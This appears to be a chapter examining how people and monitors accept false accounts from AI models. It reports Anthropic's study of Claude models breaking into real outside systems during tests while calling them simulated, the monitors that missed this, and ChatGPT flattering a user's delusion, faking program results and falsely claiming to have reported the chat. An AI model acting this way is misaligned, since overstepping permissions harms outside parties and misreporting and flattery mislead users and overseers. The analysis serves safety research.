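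The 79% therefore shows that the context changed how the model read the evidence, but not that the context misled it. The change in the model's answers during the run is stronger evidence of bias. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400. Signs that the internet was real kept accumulating during that time, so a model that weighed them fairly should have acknowledged the risk more often.

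The software compacted the model's context twice during the run, shortening the record of the session to make room for more. The rate of acknowledgement fell to near zero after one compaction and jumped to about 40% after the other. Compacting a long session is evidently no substitute for a fresh context, perhaps because the shortened record can keep the conclusion but omit the evidence against it.

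An unreleased research model behind another of the incidents had a similar but weaker bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate instance judged 66% of it that way.

### Editing the transcript

Another way to test a model's explanation of its behaviour is to change the facts it cites. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the systems were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. The researchers returned to chosen points in the transcripts, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. They did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, which had explained instead that it recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part.

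The table shows how often each model went on to act against systems outside the test.

| Added to the transcript | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 45% | 69% |
| Signs that the system is real | About 45% | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | – | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | – | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model's actions hardly changed. The same signs made no difference to Opus 4.7, as expected of a model that already called the target real. Notices about permission made a large difference to Opus 4.7, and most of its remaining actions after seeing the notice were reading pages and data. The test therefore supports Opus 4.7's explanation of why it acted and undermines Mythos 5's.

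Mythos 5's stated belief had some bearing on its behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed near-certainty that the harm was real before it would stop. That is reckless, but not the same as lying about its beliefs, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

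The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when one step of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three steps did. They saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. A correction early in a long session may therefore have little effect on what a model does later.

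The reviewers in July had been somewhat reassured that the unreleased research model recognised a real company and stopped on its own. When the researchers replayed that moment for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same factors kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. A reviewer who reads a single transcript can't tell how typical its outcome is.

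### Asking the model to explain itself

Interviewing the models gave less reliable results. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. The question added no new evidence, but in 56% of cases the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

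Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the company's system. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. By asking for a specific source, they found a gap in its authorisation that a yes-or-no question had not revealed. But the wording also hinted at the answer they expected, and a sycophantic model might have denied having a permission that it really had.

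The researchers also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 points in the transcript, and at 44 of them a tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such descriptions can include false details.

All these experiments on Mythos 5 start from a single run. Hundreds of replays can show what the model tends to do from that point in the transcript, but they are not hundreds of separate incidents.

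### Caveats about the graders

People could not read all the replays and answers, so model graders classified most of them. The researchers designed the graders and read outputs the graders flagged. Because the researchers could not check everything, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

If a share $p$ of replays contain some behaviour, and the grader reports it in a share $H$ of those and a share $F$ of the rest, the measured rate is

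$$F + (H-F)\,p$$

Suppose $H$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%. True rates of 50% and 20% then appear as 45% and 24%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, but the higher rate still appears higher.

This reassurance depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rate in both conditions. If the grader reads the model's reasoning, an edit that changes how persuasive that reasoning is may change $H$ and $F$ as well as the behaviour. The risk is smaller when the grader only has to recognise a specific action, so the results on what the models did are more dependable than those on what they acknowledged.

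### The incident that the search missed

In July, an AI agent searched for transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of them and reported three incidents, the earliest from April. But the agent had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for an outside investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

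The reviewers could not have found this incident by reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully, because the search determined which transcripts they read. Most measures of review quality don't account for this kind of error. If a judge catches 95% of the failures it receives, but the search passes on only 75% of all failures, the whole process catches about 71%.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that contained such signs. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

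The known incidents served as a test of the new search, much like planted errors, but four are too few to show that it rarely misses incidents. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The four may also have been easier to find than others, since people had already found them by other means.

### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors, models that check other models' work for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the incidents. One monitor reads transcripts afterwards, looking mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

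The monitor had made the same mistake as July's human reviewers. Both read that the environment was simulated and believed it. Even a very capable second reviewer adds little if it gets its facts from the same account.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised the alarm because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. When the monitor saw only the messages, actions and results, it flagged nothing. A monitor would have caught Mythos 5 only if the reasoning was hidden. Running the monitor both ways and investigating an alarm from either run would have caught both models, but would also have raised more false alarms.

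A different monitor, meant to protect people who let Claude work unattended, checks each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Its instructions were not to block the intended activities of such security exercises, which may be why it would have allowed so many actions. New monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably caught all the behaviour, but that is easier when the designers already know what to look for.

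### Re-creating the incident

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. They included no cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated and real and no permitted solution. The researchers therefore built one with an in-house version of Petri, their auditing agent. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

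| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

With 150 runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so all the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

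Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in the re-creation. A model that recognises a simulation and then acts as if nothing is at stake has interpreted the evidence correctly, though Anthropic still considers the behaviour worrying because models can't always tell whether a situation is real. The experiment therefore shows that Mythos 5 readily takes harmful actions under these conditions, but it doesn't show that biased reasoning is the cause.

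The newer models' better results are ambiguous in the same way. Training may have improved the models, or they may more often recognise a test and behave well because of it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagreed about this after a separate incident during the institute's own tests of Mythos 5.

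Anthropic's results don't quite support its claim that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all the re-creations. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. In a third scenario, based on an attack by OpenAI's models, no production model did anything harmful to the simulated outside company.

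Anthropic had some earlier warning about Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, but only one was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake. In a later experiment, further training with more of these tasks reduced the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

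Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. METR had not published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026, and its other autumn reports on Anthropic address different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

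The September reading is still Anthropic's assessment of its own models. It is more believable than July's partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic, and partly because the company released the Mythos 5 transcript so others could repeat the analysis.

### Fifty reassurances in one conversation

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, had to judge a model's claims without a research team to test them. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks the conversation led to a supposed mathematical discovery that could break the encryption protecting global payments. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analysed the full record in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025), which DT Next reprinted. Brooks had written about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT more than a million.

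Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. When he first asked whether he sounded delusional, eight hours after the question about pi, it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy".

Fifty answers from one model in one conversation are worth less than fifty independent opinions. The formula for the error of an average, from the discussion of panels reviewing papers, gives some idea of how much less. If the errors of the 50 answers had a correlation of 0.9, their average would be only as informative as about 1.1 independent answers. Brooks mostly learned from asking again that the conversation had not changed direction.

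Brooks asked for evidence as well as opinions. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to test the theory against encryption, made little progress, and then faked success. Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the material for the Times and found neither the formulas nor the programs convincing. A demonstration is useful to a reviewer only if someone other than the target model runs it or can follow it.

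At ChatGPT's suggestion, Brooks also wrote to security experts and government agencies. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT's explanation was that the findings were so serious. Mythos 5 had similarly explained away contrary evidence. When outside security scanners reacted to its actions, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. A reviewer can't test an explanation that fits any result, so it helps to ask in advance what observation would prove an explanation wrong.

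Brooks's friends didn't provide an independent check either. One of them, Louis, saw screenshots of the conversation, replied "You might be onto something!" and was drawn into the delusion too. His information came from the same source as Brooks's.

### A different model or a fresh context

Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini's reply put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange ChatGPT wrote that the discovery was not real.

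Gemini was made by a different company from ChatGPT, and it had not taken part in the conversation. To find out which difference mattered, Hill and Freedman gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, including ChatGPT's replies, and the model had to write the next reply to Brooks. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation.

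| | Continuing the conversation | Starting fresh |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Reassured Brooks | No test |
| Gemini | Confirmed his breakthroughs | Rejected the claims |
| Claude Opus 4 | Confirmed his breakthroughs | No test |

Three models from three companies gave similar answers inside the conversation, so changing the model was not enough to change the result. Gemini gave opposite answers inside and outside the conversation, which suggests that the fresh context made the difference. The short excerpts also show that a conversation does not have to be very long to have this effect if the earlier replies treat the claims as true.

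The evidence has gaps, however. Nobody reports asking ChatGPT in a fresh session, and the article doesn't name the version of Gemini that Brooks used, which may not have been 2.5 Flash. Brooks also gave Gemini a summary instead of the conversation. By then he had serious doubts, and extraordinary claims look less plausible listed in one message than introduced one at a time. In the one exchange that the article describes, Brooks said that he had never doubted the chatbot and hadn't eaten that day, and the models encouraged him to eat while confirming his breakthroughs. He wasn't asking whether the theory was true, and a direct question might have produced a better answer.

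Anthropic's experiment with isolated tool outputs fills part of the gap because it changed the context but kept the same model. In a fresh context, Mythos 5 recognised evidence that it had explained away in the original one. The fresh context helped much more than in Song's experiment with planted errors, where a fresh session scored only slightly higher than the original. One likely reason is that the planted errors were hard to spot in any context, whereas anyone who had not followed the story from the beginning could easily doubt Brooks's claims.

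Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for Hill and Freedman, pointed out that ChatGPT can carry information from earlier chats into a new one. OpenAI had introduced this memory feature three months before the conversation began, and it is on by default. Someone who wants a fresh context to check an idea should turn the feature off before opening a new chat, or use a service that has never seen the idea.

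### Steven Adler's analysis

Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and worked on safety there, later read the whole conversation. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that after the illusion broke, ChatGPT told Brooks it had reported the conversation to OpenAI and that people there would review it as a serious incident. ChatGPT had no means of doing this, but it was so insistent that Adler wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed it had not. Adler could not have settled the question by reading the transcript more closely, because the only evidence there was ChatGPT's own claim.

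Adler also found that simple automatic checks could have identified the problem. According to Futurism, classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI already had classifiers for detecting such excessive validation, but they were disconnected from the rest of its safety process. Such a classifier doesn't depend on assessing the mathematics, so it can flag the problem even when a judge of the theory might be fooled. But agreement is sometimes correct, so to interpret the 85% figure, OpenAI would need the rate in ordinary conversations where the user is right.

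OpenAI's support staff missed the problem too. Brooks sent them excerpts and a description of the harm he had suffered, and received mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

Adler recommends prompting users to end long chats and start new ones, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade as a chat gets longer. This fits the Times's tests, but neither Adler nor the Times measured how often a new chat would break such a delusion. OpenAI says the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

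### From single cases to rates

Both cases show that reviewers can accept a false account from a model, and the follow-up tests give some idea of how this happens. The cases can't show how often it happens, because false accounts that are still generally believed don't get reported. People learned of these two only because somebody eventually checked.

Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. The estimate counts only cases that reached the press or researchers. Louie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such reports as anecdotal and say it is still unclear how these conversations develop.

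Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people. The estimate includes people who were already ill and people whose chatbot did nothing to encourage them, and it would leave out someone who calmly accepts a false proof. Adler warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

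The rate for the Claude incidents depends almost entirely on which runs one counts. The three incidents reported in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or 0.004%, but most of those runs may never have given the model a chance to attack a real organisation. In the re-creation, every run offered a similar chance and no permitted way to finish the task, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, and nobody knows how often ordinary users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.
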